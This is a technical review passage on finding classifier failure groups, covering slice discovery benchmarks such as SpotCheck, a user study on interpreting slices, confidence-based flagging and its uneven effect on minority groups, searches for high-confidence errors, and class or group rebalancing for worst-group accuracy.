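SpotCheck, the test that Plumb and colleagues built, uses simple drawings of squares, rectangles, circles and text. The classifier has to decide whether a drawing contains a square. Six to eight features, such as the colour of the circle or the texture of the background, vary from image to image.

Each network has one to three blindspots, each a combination of five to seven feature values, such as a striped orange square with text on a speckled background. If every feature takes its two values equally often, a five-feature blindspot covers about 1 image in 32 and a seven-feature one about 1 in 128.

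Plumb and colleagues created the blindspots by mislabelling every training image in them. The networks then classified about 99% of the images outside the blindspots correctly and almost none of those inside, so other important failing groups are unlikely.

The study generated 100 such configurations and used them to compare four methods, each of which could return up to ten slices. Two of them, Spotlight and Domino, were described earlier. A third, Barlow, fits a decision tree to the features of a separate network trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input.

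PlaneSpot, their own method, starts from the classifier's penultimate-layer features for the images of one class. It uses scvis to compress these features to two numbers per image. It then adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third number and fits a mixture of Gaussians to the result. Each Gaussian is a candidate slice, and PlaneSpot ranks the slices by error rate times number of errors.

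The last column of the table comes from a similar experiment on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The low false discovery rates leave out much of what a developer would have to read. Plumb and colleagues counted slices from the top of each list only until the method reached its discovery rate, and they excluded every configuration in which the method found nothing. A developer who read all ten slices could find many more false alarms.

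On COCO, the discovery rates are much lower even though both thresholds were 0.5 instead of 0.8. In one configuration, the task was to detect whether a photograph contained an animal, and the planted failures were "zebras" and "elephants with people". The networks learned all of their planted failures in only 65 of the 90 configurations, and the discovery rates come from those 65. Plumb and colleagues could not calculate false discovery rates for COCO, because these networks probably have natural blindspots as well.

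The ranking of the methods also changed, with Domino overtaking Spotlight. Plumb and colleagues swapped the embeddings and found that Domino's use of CLIP explained part of the difference. CLIP learned from photographs, so it probably represents COCO images better than drawings of squares.

SpotCheck is an easy test in another respect. Its classifiers fail almost completely inside a blindspot and hardly ever outside it, so nearly every error comes from a blindspot. Errors are a much weaker signal when a classifier relies only partly on a shortcut. For example, Liu and colleagues' ordinary Waterbirds network still classified 73% of the waterbirds on land correctly.

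### What lowers the discovery rate

All four methods found a smaller share of the blindspots when a network had more of them, on both the drawings and the photographs. On the drawings, their false discovery rates also rose. This matters because many earlier tests, including the one Eyuboglu and colleagues used for Domino, planted a single failing slice in each classifier.

Much of the trouble came from merging, in which a method puts two or more blindspots into the same slice. If two equally large blindspots are merged, the slice has a precision of at most 0.5 for each. With a precision threshold of 0.8, both blindspots count as missed and the slice counts as a false discovery. Someone looking through the slice might notice that the classifier was failing, but would have trouble describing when.

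Narrow blindspots were also harder to find. On the drawings, every method except Spotlight did worse as the number of features defining a blindspot rose from five to seven. On COCO, all four methods did worse on blindspots defined by a combination such as "elephants with people" than on those defined by a single object.

Plumb and colleagues had to separate this effect from the effect of having several blindspots, because a network with more planted blindspots was less likely to learn the narrow ones. They ran 82 configurations that varied only the number of blindspots and 70 that varied only how narrow they were, and both effects remained. In these runs, PlaneSpot's overall lead on COCO also turned out to depend on the mix of failures, since it did better than Domino when there were several blindspots but worse when there was one broad one.

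All four methods were also less likely to find a blindspot that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. What defined the blindspot made less difference to PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own features, than to Barlow and Domino, which use features from other networks.

Plumb and colleagues tuned every method on 20 extra SpotCheck configurations whose blindspots they knew, and changing the settings made a large difference for many of the methods. A developer looking for unknown groups has no known blindspots to tune on. Average results can also hide differences between settings. Two values of Spotlight's minimum slice size gave nearly the same average result but differed clearly in how well they found blindspots of different widths. A classifier with both broad and narrow failures may therefore have no single best setting.

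Konforti and colleagues suggest choosing the number of slices for their concept-based method, CB-SLICE, by increasing it until the method's training loss stops improving. On an artificial task of adding two handwritten digits, the loss stopped improving at between five and ten slices, and the match with the true groups levelled off in the same range. They show this for only one dataset, and the rule doesn't carry over directly to methods with a different loss.

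### Do people draw the right conclusion from a slice?

If a method finds a set of images but doesn't name it, somebody has to look at the images and work out what the classifier gets wrong. Johnson and colleagues tested this step with 15 computer science students who had some experience of machine learning. The classifier was an ordinary network trained on COCO, with no planted failures.

The researchers took 20 slices from Domino, 20 from PlaneSpot and, for comparison, 20 random samples of misclassified images. All 60 concerned the network's failure to detect one of five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each participant saw the top 20 images of 12 slices, without knowing where they came from, and for each slice wrote down a hypothesis about a group on which the network seemed to do badly. Three people saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

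To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank images by how well they fitted the description and then confirmed up to 40 matches by eye. They called the hypothesis correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. For 44 hypotheses they found fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136 to check.

The table gives the results. The number checked in each row is an estimate worked out from the published percentages, standard errors and totals.

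| Source of the images | Hypotheses checked, out of 60 | Correct, of those checked | Average number of images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | about 51 | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | about 41 | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | about 44 | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. With so few hypotheses, PlaneSpot's 14-point lead could easily be due to chance. The comparison may also slightly favor Domino, because CLIP was used both to produce Domino's slices and to retrieve the images for the check.

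The percentages would be lower if they included the hypotheses that nobody could check. By these estimates, about 32 out of 60 hypotheses were confirmed for Domino, 20 for PlaneSpot and 18 for random errors. Some of the unchecked hypotheses may be right, but a description that fits fewer than 15 images in a large dataset is hard for a developer to act on.

Participants often described the same slice differently. All three people gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three gave different ones for 30%.

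The study found no sign that a hypothesis is more reliable when it fits more of the images in the slice. The rank correlation between the number of matching images and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

This is a problem for attempts to evaluate slices without known groups. Yu and colleagues propose to score a slice by its *manifold compactness*, the average number of nearest-neighbour links between its members:

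$$\mathrm{MC}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i,\,j \in S} q_{ij},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is 1 for a linked pair, as in their own method, MCSD. On two of the three types of slice in the dcbench benchmark, this score ranked four methods in the same order as precision did. On the slices caused by spurious correlations, it put Spotlight above Domino, while precision put Domino above Spotlight. The score also favours MCSD, because MCSD searches for slices with many such links. More importantly, a compact slice shows only that its images are alike, and the user study gives little reason to infer from this that the classifier fails on every image of that kind.

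### The selection effect

The likely reason is that slice discovery methods look for errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that returned only the misclassified 10% would produce a coherent slice with 0% accuracy. Anyone who looked at it would wrongly conclude that the classifier can't handle zebras with people.

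The distortion is easy to calculate. Let $e$ be the classifier's true error rate on a group, $a$ the share of the group's misclassified images that end up in the slice, and $b$ the share of its correctly classified ones. The error rate in the slice is

$$e_{\text{slice}} = \frac{e\,a}{e\,a + (1 - e)\,b}.$$

If a group of 1,000 images has an error rate of 10%, a slice that contains 80% of the 100 misclassified images and 5% of the 900 correct ones has 80 errors among 125 images, an error rate of 64%. The slice's error rate matches the group's only if the slice contains the same percentage of the group's misclassified images as of its correct ones, so the method must not favour errors when it chooses among the group's members.

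Precision can't reveal this problem, because all 125 images belong to the group and the slice would score 100%. SpotCheck can't reveal it either, because its networks misclassify nearly everything inside a blindspot, so the slice's error rate is close to the true one.

On real datasets, a feature shared by the images in a slice may not explain why the classifier fails on them. In a test on CheXpert chest X-rays, Yu and colleagues' method returned a slice of ill patients on which the classifier's accuracy was 31.5%, compared with 45.5% for ill patients overall. The images sampled from the slice were all frontal views, but so are about 85% of the images in Bissoto and colleagues' CheXpert test set. If the share is similar among ill patients, the classifier's accuracy on their frontal views would be at least about 36%, even if it got every other view right. The slice must then contain harder-than-average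 frontal X-rays, and the view alone doesn't explain why they are hard.

Running the method on new images doesn't remove the effect if the classifier's predictions still help decide which images go into the slice, as they do in the simplified Domino that Bissoto and colleagues use. In their 2025 experiments on skin lesions, they found a subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with only 5% accuracy, which means the classifier must have called about 95% of the benign lesions malignant. The subgroup may share some visual property that causes false alarms, but part of what its members have in common is that the classifier called them malignant.

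The remedy is to treat the slice as a source of hypotheses. A developer describes the suspected group, collects images that fit the description without looking at the predictions, and then measures the error rate on those images. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) takes this approach with SemSlicer, a tool that is meant to find every example that meets a stated criterion, including those the model gets right. Johnson and colleagues suggest also showing users counterexamples, which are images that fit the user's description but that the classifier handles correctly.

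### Benchmarks and audits since 2025

Newer tests have not confirmed SpotCheck's ranking. PlaneSpot came last of four methods when Yu and colleagues reran dcbench, well behind Domino on all three types of slice. This may be partly because dcbench plants one failing slice per classifier, whereas PlaneSpot's advantage on COCO appeared when classifiers had several.

On SpotCheck, Wang and colleagues' 2023 method, InfEmbed, had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot but also made more false discoveries. The two sets of results aren't fully comparable. Wang and colleagues recreated the benchmark with only some of its features, and the figures they list for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino are almost the same as in the original paper.

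The methods rank in a different order again in a 2026 comparison by Konforti and colleagues. The table gives precision among the top ten, then precision over the whole slice, for ordinary networks. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, and MNIST-Sum is the digit-adding task.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.44 / 0.14 |
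| GEORGE | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.33 / 0.23 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| k-means | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.05 |

Spotlight found 79% of the blindspots in SpotCheck, but here it does no better than k-means, which does not use the classifier's errors. Domino's top ten examples are the best on three of the four datasets, though its lead on CelebA is negligible. HiBug2 has the purest whole slices on three of the four. Which method looks best therefore depends on whether a developer wants a few clear examples or a usable set of group labels.

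MNIST-Sum also shows that artificial images don't guarantee high scores. Its failing groups are pairs of ones that lack their usual red colour and pairs of twos that are rare in training. Domino and GEORGE are both worse at finding these groups than the ones in MetaShift. Scores may depend as much on how completely the classifier fails on a group as on whether the images are real.

Researchers can also count false discoveries on photographs. Zhang and colleagues corrected every prediction outside the described groups in their GH-ESD benchmark, so its list of failures is complete. In SpotCheck's terms, their results for object detection amount to a 90% discovery rate and a 26% false discovery rate for GH-ESD, compared with 71% and 64% for HiBug2.

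These figures are much higher than the COCO discovery rates of 2022, but the two were measured differently, so the increase isn't evidence that the gap between artificial and real data has closed. Here a language model decided whether a hypothesis matched a group, whereas Plumb and colleagues required the slices that belonged to a group to together contain at least half of its images. Even with the corrected predictions, FACTS had a precision of only 0.28 among the top ten. FACTS was designed for whole images, so Zhang and colleagues had to adapt it by counting an image as an error if the prediction for any object in it was wrong.

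HiBug2's suspected groups overlap heavily, so the number of groups it lists is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the detector has. *HiBug2* reports an experiment in which repairing one such group also improved the model on groups that shared some of its tags. But Plumb and colleagues cite research in which fixing one failure often made others worse, so correcting the groups a method finds may worsen the model's performance on a group it misses.

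The contrast between planted and natural failures also appears in medical images. In 2025, Bissoto and colleagues added two marks to real chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each mark appeared in 60% to 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and in 20% to 40% of the others. Without any information about the marks, the simplified Domino produced subgroups for all four combinations, with accuracies close to the true ones. It also returned at least one subgroup that matched none of them. Since the X-rays were real, nobody could say whether that subgroup was a false discovery or a weakness the researchers hadn't planted.

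Without planted marks, the results are harder to interpret. In the 2026 audit by Bissoto and colleagues, accuracy in 11 of the 15 discovered subgroups differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images. Only one subgroup differed significantly in AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off or on disease prevalence. Some of the accuracy gaps could therefore come from differences in prevalence or from how the method sorts images by prediction. However, AUC differences are also harder to detect in small subgroups.

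One finding looks more like a real discovery. The researchers noticed that many patients in the subgroup with the second-lowest accuracy had pacemakers. When they replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a pacemaker subgroup appeared again, also with the second-lowest accuracy. Other subgroups depended on the embedding. BiomedCLIP produced four associated with lung disease and one of older patients. CLIP produced none of these, but it found one of men with a high body mass index.

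## Do these methods catch errors that low-confidence flagging misses?

*Confidence flagging* is a much simpler way to guard against errors. The classifier answers when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise withholds its prediction or sends the input to a person. This works on one new input at a time and requires no labels. A developer can set the threshold on unlabelled data, based on what share of inputs people have time to review.

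Group discovery needs labelled data that includes some failures. Yu and colleagues note that this usually means a separate validation set. The method produces a set of examples or a rule for recognising them. For catching errors, the extra labels are worthwhile only if the classifier makes many errors with high confidence, since a confidence threshold would catch the others.

### What a threshold does to the worst group

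A classifier's *coverage* is the share of inputs it answers. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) measured how accuracy changes in each group as coverage falls. It used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and a version of the CheXpert X-ray dataset. In the X-ray task, the classifier must detect fluid around the lung, and the spurious attribute is a support device such as a chest tube.

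With standard training, average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the networks withheld more of their low-confidence predictions. The worst group did much less well:

- On CelebA, its accuracy fell.
- On Waterbirds, CivilComments and the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, it rose from 65% at full coverage to 75% at half coverage, while accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. The threshold removed more than three quarters of the next-worst group's error rate but less than a third of the worst group's.

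Jones and colleagues also tried a different measure of confidence, based on how much a network's output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. The results were similar or slightly worse.

A confidence threshold can lower accuracy on a minority group. Suppose the group has 100 cases and the classifier gets 40 right. If the threshold removes 25 of the 40 correct predictions but only 15 of the 60 errors, 60 predictions remain and 15 are right. Accuracy on the group drops from 40% to 25%.

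A developer who looked only at average accuracy could miss this. Suppose there are 900 other cases, and the classifier gets 855 of them right. With the threshold, it answers 765 of them and gets 750 right. Across all 1,000 cases, accuracy on the ones it answers rises from 89.5% to 92.7%.

To measure how unevenly a threshold treats the groups, Jones and colleagues compare it with a *group-agnostic reference*. The reference keeps the same total numbers of correct and incorrect predictions as the threshold does, but chooses them at random without regard to group. Its accuracy on group $g$ is

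$$\tilde A_g = \frac{C_g\, r_C}{C_g\, r_C + I_g\, r_I},$$

where $C_g$ and $I_g$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions in the group at full coverage, and $r_C$ and $r_I$ are the shares of all correct and all incorrect predictions that pass the threshold.

In the example, 765 of the 895 correct predictions (85%) and 60 of the 105 errors (57%) pass the threshold. At those rates, the minority group would keep about 34 correct predictions and 34 errors, for an accuracy of 50%. Abstaining at the same rates in every group would have raised the minority group's accuracy by 10 points, but the threshold lowered it by 15. On all five real datasets, the worst group did worse with the threshold than with the reference.

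### Why confident errors collect in one group

Jones and colleagues explain these results using the *margin*, which equals the confidence for a correct prediction and the negative of the confidence for an incorrect one. A threshold removes the predictions whose margins are closest to zero. They prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions that includes the bell curve, raising the threshold steadily improves a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below 50%.

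Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier answers only when its confidence is 1 or more, a starting accuracy of 40% falls to 32%, while one of 60% rises to 68%. This fits CelebA, where accuracy on the worst group was below 50% when the classifier answered every case. The theorem doesn't cover Waterbirds or the X-rays, where accuracy on the worst group started above 50% but the group's margins were skewed towards confident errors.

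Even a group whose accuracy starts above 50% can easily fall behind the group-agnostic reference. To keep up at every threshold, the worst group must have a much higher proportion of borderline predictions (margins near zero) than the other groups. If accuracy is 70% on the worst group and 95% on the rest, that proportion must be at least six times as high in the worst group (0.30/0.05).

Confidence flagging worked much better on networks trained with group DRO. Their worst-group accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the same rate as with the reference. Jones and colleagues trained these networks with the true groups, and didn't test whether discovered groups would have the same effect.

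### The same problem in image-text models

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) still lists uneven abstention across groups as a risk, and recommends reporting results by group. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested whether the problem also affects image-text models used without further training. They classified Waterbirds images by comparing them with text prompts, and measured confidence as the gap between the two classes' scores. The table gives the error rate among the images the model answered, first on average and then for the worst group.

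| Model and prompts | 90% answered | 80% answered | 70% answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, names of 200 species | 12.6% / 30.6% | 9.8% / 28.1% | 6.9% / 24.0% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, "waterbird" and "landbird" | 27.9% / 57.2% | 26.0% / 58.9% | 24.6% / 60.8% |
| LAION's CLIP, "waterbird" and "landbird" | 37.2% / 73.0% | 36.2% / 76.7% | 34.7% / 78.6% |

The coverages are targets, and actual coverage differs by up to about three points. In the last two rows, the model gets more than half of the worst group wrong, and abstaining raises that group's error rate, as the 50% rule would suggest. In the first row, abstaining lowers the worst group's error rate, but by less than the group-agnostic reference would. At 80% coverage, the error rate on that group is 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the reference.

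Birds on the "wrong" background tended to get lower confidence, even when the model classified them correctly. With a threshold that let OpenAI's CLIP with species names answer 80% of all images, it answered only 67% of those in its least-answered group. A threshold can therefore send many minority-group images for review and still let through too many of that group's errors.

Changing the confidence score did not solve the problem. Sahoo and colleagues tried using the top class's score instead of the gap between the top two classes' scores. For the model in the first row, this made coverage more even across the groups, but the average error rate at 80% coverage rose from 9.8% to 12.2%, with no clear change for the worst group. On NICO++, the photographs of objects in different contexts, the change raised the error rate in the worst context by 5 to 7 points. The original score had also been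 less harmful on NICO++, since none of the three models did clearly worse than the reference.

### Searching for confident errors

Older research looks directly for *unknown unknowns*, the errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the developer has a finished classifier, unlabelled inputs, and a person who can label a limited number of them.

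One experiment used 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, half for training and half for testing. Training images were removed until all the remaining dogs were black and none of the remaining cats were. A classifier trained on these images can confidently label a white dog as a cat. The search covered test images that the classifier labelled "cat" with a confidence above 65%, and a person could label 20% of them.

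The method first divides these images into partitions with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description. It then has to decide which partition to sample from next. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Leaving out some adjustments, the algorithm picks the partition $i$ with the highest value of

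$$\bar u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the average reward from that partition so far, $n_i$ is the number of images labelled from it, and $n$ is the number labelled overall. An error earns a reward of 1, minus a small labelling cost. The second term is large for partitions that the search has hardly explored.

Suppose there are two partitions and labelling is free. The search has found 4 errors among 10 images from the first and none among 3 images from the second. The first partition scores 1.12 and the second 1.31, so the search tries the second again. After two more images from the second without an error, the scores are 1.14 and 1.04, and the search returns to the first.

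In the pet photographs, the search sampled often from partitions of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and less often from a partition of white cats. Across four datasets, one of photographs and three of text, the search came closer to the best possible total reward than labelling the least confident predictions first did. The comparison excluded all predictions below 65% confidence, where confidence flagging would normally start.

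In 2018, Bansal and Weld objected that counting errors encourages a search to collect many that are nearly the same. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, describe their alternative, a *coverage* objective:

$$U = \sum_{x} c_x \, \max_{q \in S} \mathrm{sim}(x, q).$$

Here $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence on input $x$, $S$ is the set of errors found so far, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity. The score is high when every confident prediction has a discovered error nearby. ("Coverage" here has nothing to do with the share of inputs answered.)

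Maurer and Bennette tested this on four datasets, drawing 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each and allowing 100 labels per search. On every dataset, labelling the least confident predictions first scored higher on Bansal and Weld's objective than their own search did. The objective rewards errors near confident predictions, even errors the classifier made with low confidence, which are easier to find.

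### Do the searches find more than confidence predicts?

A classifier that is 70% confident should be wrong 30% of the time. Finding 15 errors among 50 such predictions reveals nothing that the confidence scores hadn't already indicated. Maurer and Bennette therefore divide the number of errors found by the number expected:

$$\mathrm{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{q \in Q} (1 - c_q)},$$

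where $Q$ is the set of labelled inputs. An SDR (standardized discovery ratio) above 1 means the classifier was overconfident on the inputs that the search selected.

*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) uses the same ratio in a stricter test. The researchers first recalibrated each network on validation data, so that simple miscalibration would not explain the result. They then compared five searches on datasets of pets, faces and shoes, with 1,000 runs on each. Each run used 2,000 test images that the network had assigned to the class of interest with more than 65% confidence, with a limit of 50 labels.

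On the pets and the shoes, the searches of Lakkaraju and colleagues and of Bansal and Weld found errors at about the rate that confidence predicted (ratios near 1), as did random sampling and least-confident-first. On the faces, all four had ratios of nearly 2, but that network was badly overconfident because the researchers had trained it on colour photographs and tested it on grey ones.

The fifth search, Bennette and colleagues' own, did better on all three datasets. It measures how small a change to each image will flip the network's prediction, then selects the images that needed much less change than others with the same confidence. On the pet images, it found errors at four times the expected rate after 20 labels and more than twice after 50. The first errors it found were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds. The training set had no black cats, so a person looking at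 these images could guess that the network associated light colours with cats.

But the least-confident-first search and Bansal and Weld's search found the most errors with the same budget of 50 labels. An invented example shows how both results can be true. If one search picks 50 predictions with 68% confidence, 16 should be errors, and finding 16 gives a ratio of 1. If another picks 50 predictions with 90% confidence, 5 should be errors, and finding 12 gives a ratio of 2.4. The first search finds more errors in total, but the second finds 7 more than the confidence scores predicted.

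Confident errors can also be labelling mistakes. When accuracy on two MultiNLI groups dropped at very high confidence thresholds, Jones and colleagues read the 20 highest-confidence examples from those groups and found that 17 had the wrong label.

### From a discovered group to a flag

To flag a new input, a developer needs a rule that works without the true label. Many discovered groups don't come with such a rule. Domino's slicing functions, for example, take the true label as input, along with the embedding and the prediction.

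The Waterbirds dataset shows why the missing label matters. Suppose a developer knows that the classifier fails on waterbirds on land, and the classifier predicts "landbird" for a new photograph with a land background. Only 1.6% of the birds on land in the training data are waterbirds, and flagging every land image would send about three quarters of all images for review. A more selective rule would have to tell waterbirds from landbirds in these images, which the classifier failed to do.

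A developer could leave the label out of Domino's mixture model and estimate the chance of an error as

$$P(\text{error} \mid z, \hat y) \approx \sum_j P(S_j \mid z, \hat y)\; e_j,$$

where $z$ is the embedding, $\hat y$ is the prediction and $e_j$ is the error rate in slice $S_j$. This would help only if the embedding separates waterbirds on land from landbirds on land. The simplified Domino that Bissoto and colleagues use already omits the label, so it can assign new images to its subgroups.

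Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, came closer to flagging likely errors. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the validation images that a network got right from those it got wrong. They tested this method on a network that judged whether CelebA portraits showed old or young people. The training set had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those flagged as likely errors. The method ranked these two groups above the majority groups more reliably than the network's confidence, Domino or LfF did.

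However, this comparison counts group members rather than errors. On the unaltered CelebA data, 55% of the network's errors on old people were on women, so even a perfect detector of old women would miss the other 45%.

The detectors also depend on the true class. If the network mistakes an old woman for a young one, choosing the detector by predicted class would send her portrait to the one for young people. That detector has learned that young *men* are the hard cases, so it would probably miss the error.

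The choice of embedding mattered too. When Jain and colleagues replaced CLIP with the classifier's own penultimate-layer features, the detector's ranking closely followed the classifier's confidence. Features from another image network worked almost as well as CLIP. To catch errors that low-confidence flagging misses, a detector seems to need information that the classifier has not used.

Some of the other methods can handle new inputs directly. Garg and colleagues' classification tree outputs a suspected group for each image, and SELF measures disagreement between an early and a late model, which requires no label. An attribute described in words, such as "forest background", can be used if another model can detect it. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest withholding predictions in any partition where the search found confident errors. Doing this for a new input requires only its features, the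 prediction and the confidence.

Developers can also combine confidence with group membership. PlaneSpot includes confidence among the numbers it clusters, and Lakkaraju and colleagues found that partitions based on both features and confidence concentrated the errors better than clusters based on either alone. A developer could also rank inputs for review by their estimated chance of error. A prediction with 97% confidence in a slice where the classifier was wrong 40% of the time would then come before one with 75% confidence.

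### Comparisons at the same review budget

*DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) compares low confidence with disagreement between the classifier and a second network as ways to flag likely errors on two shortcut datasets. The method trains the second network to rely on features that matter for the task. A language model lists visual attributes of each class, and the second network learns to place images near the right attributes in CLIP's embedding space.

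The next table compares the flags. The paper does not report the share of images flagged, but its other figures imply that share and error rates of about 25% on Waterbirds and 5% on CelebA.

| Dataset and flag | Images flagged | Errors caught | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, highest class probability | 16% | 32% | 11% |
| Waterbirds, entropy | 27% | 49% | 20% |
| Waterbirds, DECIDER | 26% | 61% | 14% |
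| CelebA, highest class probability | 5.4% | 41% | 3% |
| CelebA, entropy | 5.7% | 42% | 4% |
| CelebA, DECIDER | 5.6% | 54% | 3% |

With two classes, entropy and the highest class probability rank images in the same order, so the large difference between them on Waterbirds comes only from where the threshold was set. Comparing entropy with DECIDER is more useful because both flag almost the same share of images. On each dataset, the share of errors DECIDER catches is 12 percentage points higher than the share entropy catches.

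The table shows the better of two DECIDER versions for each dataset. The other version beat entropy by less, about 4 points on Waterbirds and 2 on CelebA. The method also depends on a good list of attributes. When Subramanyam and colleagues removed five attributes from each class on Waterbirds, DECIDER caught 49% of the errors, no more than entropy did, though it still flagged fewer correct predictions.

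*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) applies a similar idea to image-text models. It checks how strongly an image matches each class's visual attributes as well as its name. Like DECIDER, it flags individual inputs without first finding a group.

A brief literature search, which included work from 2025 and 2026, found no study that compares flagging discovered groups with flagging low-confidence predictions when both send the same number of examples for review. For the ordinary Waterbirds network that Liu and colleagues tested, the two minority groups make up 5% of images and about half of all errors, if the groups occur in their training proportions. Flagging those groups perfectly would therefore catch about half of the errors. A real flag would catch fewer, and nobody seems to have reported how many errors confidence flagging would catch by reviewing the same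 5% of images, so it is hard to guess which method would catch more.

The missing experiment could work as follows:

1. Train a classifier on data with a known shortcut. Divide the held-out data into a labelled discovery set and a stream of new inputs, both with the same group proportions as the training data.
2. Run a discovery method on the labelled set, and turn its output into a rule that needs no label.
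3. Select equal numbers of inputs from the stream by lowest confidence, by the discovered rule, by a combination of the two, and at random. Repeat this for several budgets, such as 1%, 5% and 10% of the stream.
4. Count the errors each policy catches, overall and in each group, and how many of them the confidence policy misses.

The confidence policy should also have access to the labelled discovery set, for example to recalibrate the classifier. Otherwise, the discovered rule could do better just because it used more data. Labelling that set should also count toward the review budget. Labelling 1,000 images takes about as much work as reviewing 5% of a stream of 20,000, so group discovery might be worthwhile only for a classifier that stays in use for a long time.

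## Does a better worst-group score show that the group was found?

To flag a failing group or collect more examples of it, a developer has to know which examples belong to it. Most papers on error-based and cluster-based discovery instead measure the worst-group accuracy of a classifier retrained with the method's output. That score can rise even if the method has found no group. On CivilComments, for example, JTT closed most of the gap to group DRO with an error set that gave almost no information about which identity a comment mentions.

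### Balancing the classes

In three of the four benchmarks, the worst group belongs to a rare class. Waterbirds make up 23% of their training set, blond people 15% and toxic comments 11%. Any method that gives the rare class more weight will therefore tend to help the worst group, even if it ignores backgrounds, gender and identities. MultiNLI, the fourth benchmark, is a natural control because its three classes are equally common.

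Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this rival explanation in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Their *class reweighting* draws training examples so that each class appears equally often. *Group reweighting* does the same for the true groups. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

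| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Class reweighting did at least as well as JTT on average, though the differences between the first three rows were not statistically significant on any dataset. Discarding examples from the larger classes until all classes were the same size did worse than standard training, averaging 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this can throw away the few worst-group examples.

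The first row is almost as much of a problem for discovery methods as the third. Standard training on CelebA reaches 79.7% here, while Liu and colleagues reported 47.2%. A thorough search of the settings, guided by group labels, can evidently produce most of the improvement that a paper might credit to its method.

Group labels helped most on MultiNLI, where group DRO beat every other method by more than 8 points. Idrissi and colleagues think simple balancing is too blunt for this dataset, because negation words help with only a small part of it and the network has to learn other features anyway.

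### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is based on the idea that a network trained in the standard way learns the core features, but its last layer gives too much weight to the spurious ones. DFR therefore keeps the rest of the network fixed and trains a new last layer on the penultimate-layer features of held-out examples, with every group counting equally. This takes little compute but requires group labels for the held-out examples.

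LaBonte and colleagues repeated this step while balancing only the classes, which does not identify any groups. They used half of each validation set as the held-out data. The second and third columns of the table show how common the worst group is in the validation data before and after class balancing. For MultiNLI, that group is neutral pairs with a negation.

| Dataset | Worst group's share | Share after class balancing | No balancing | Classes balanced | Groups balanced (DFR) |
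|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11% | 25% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CivilComments | 6.5% | 29% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 1.0% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

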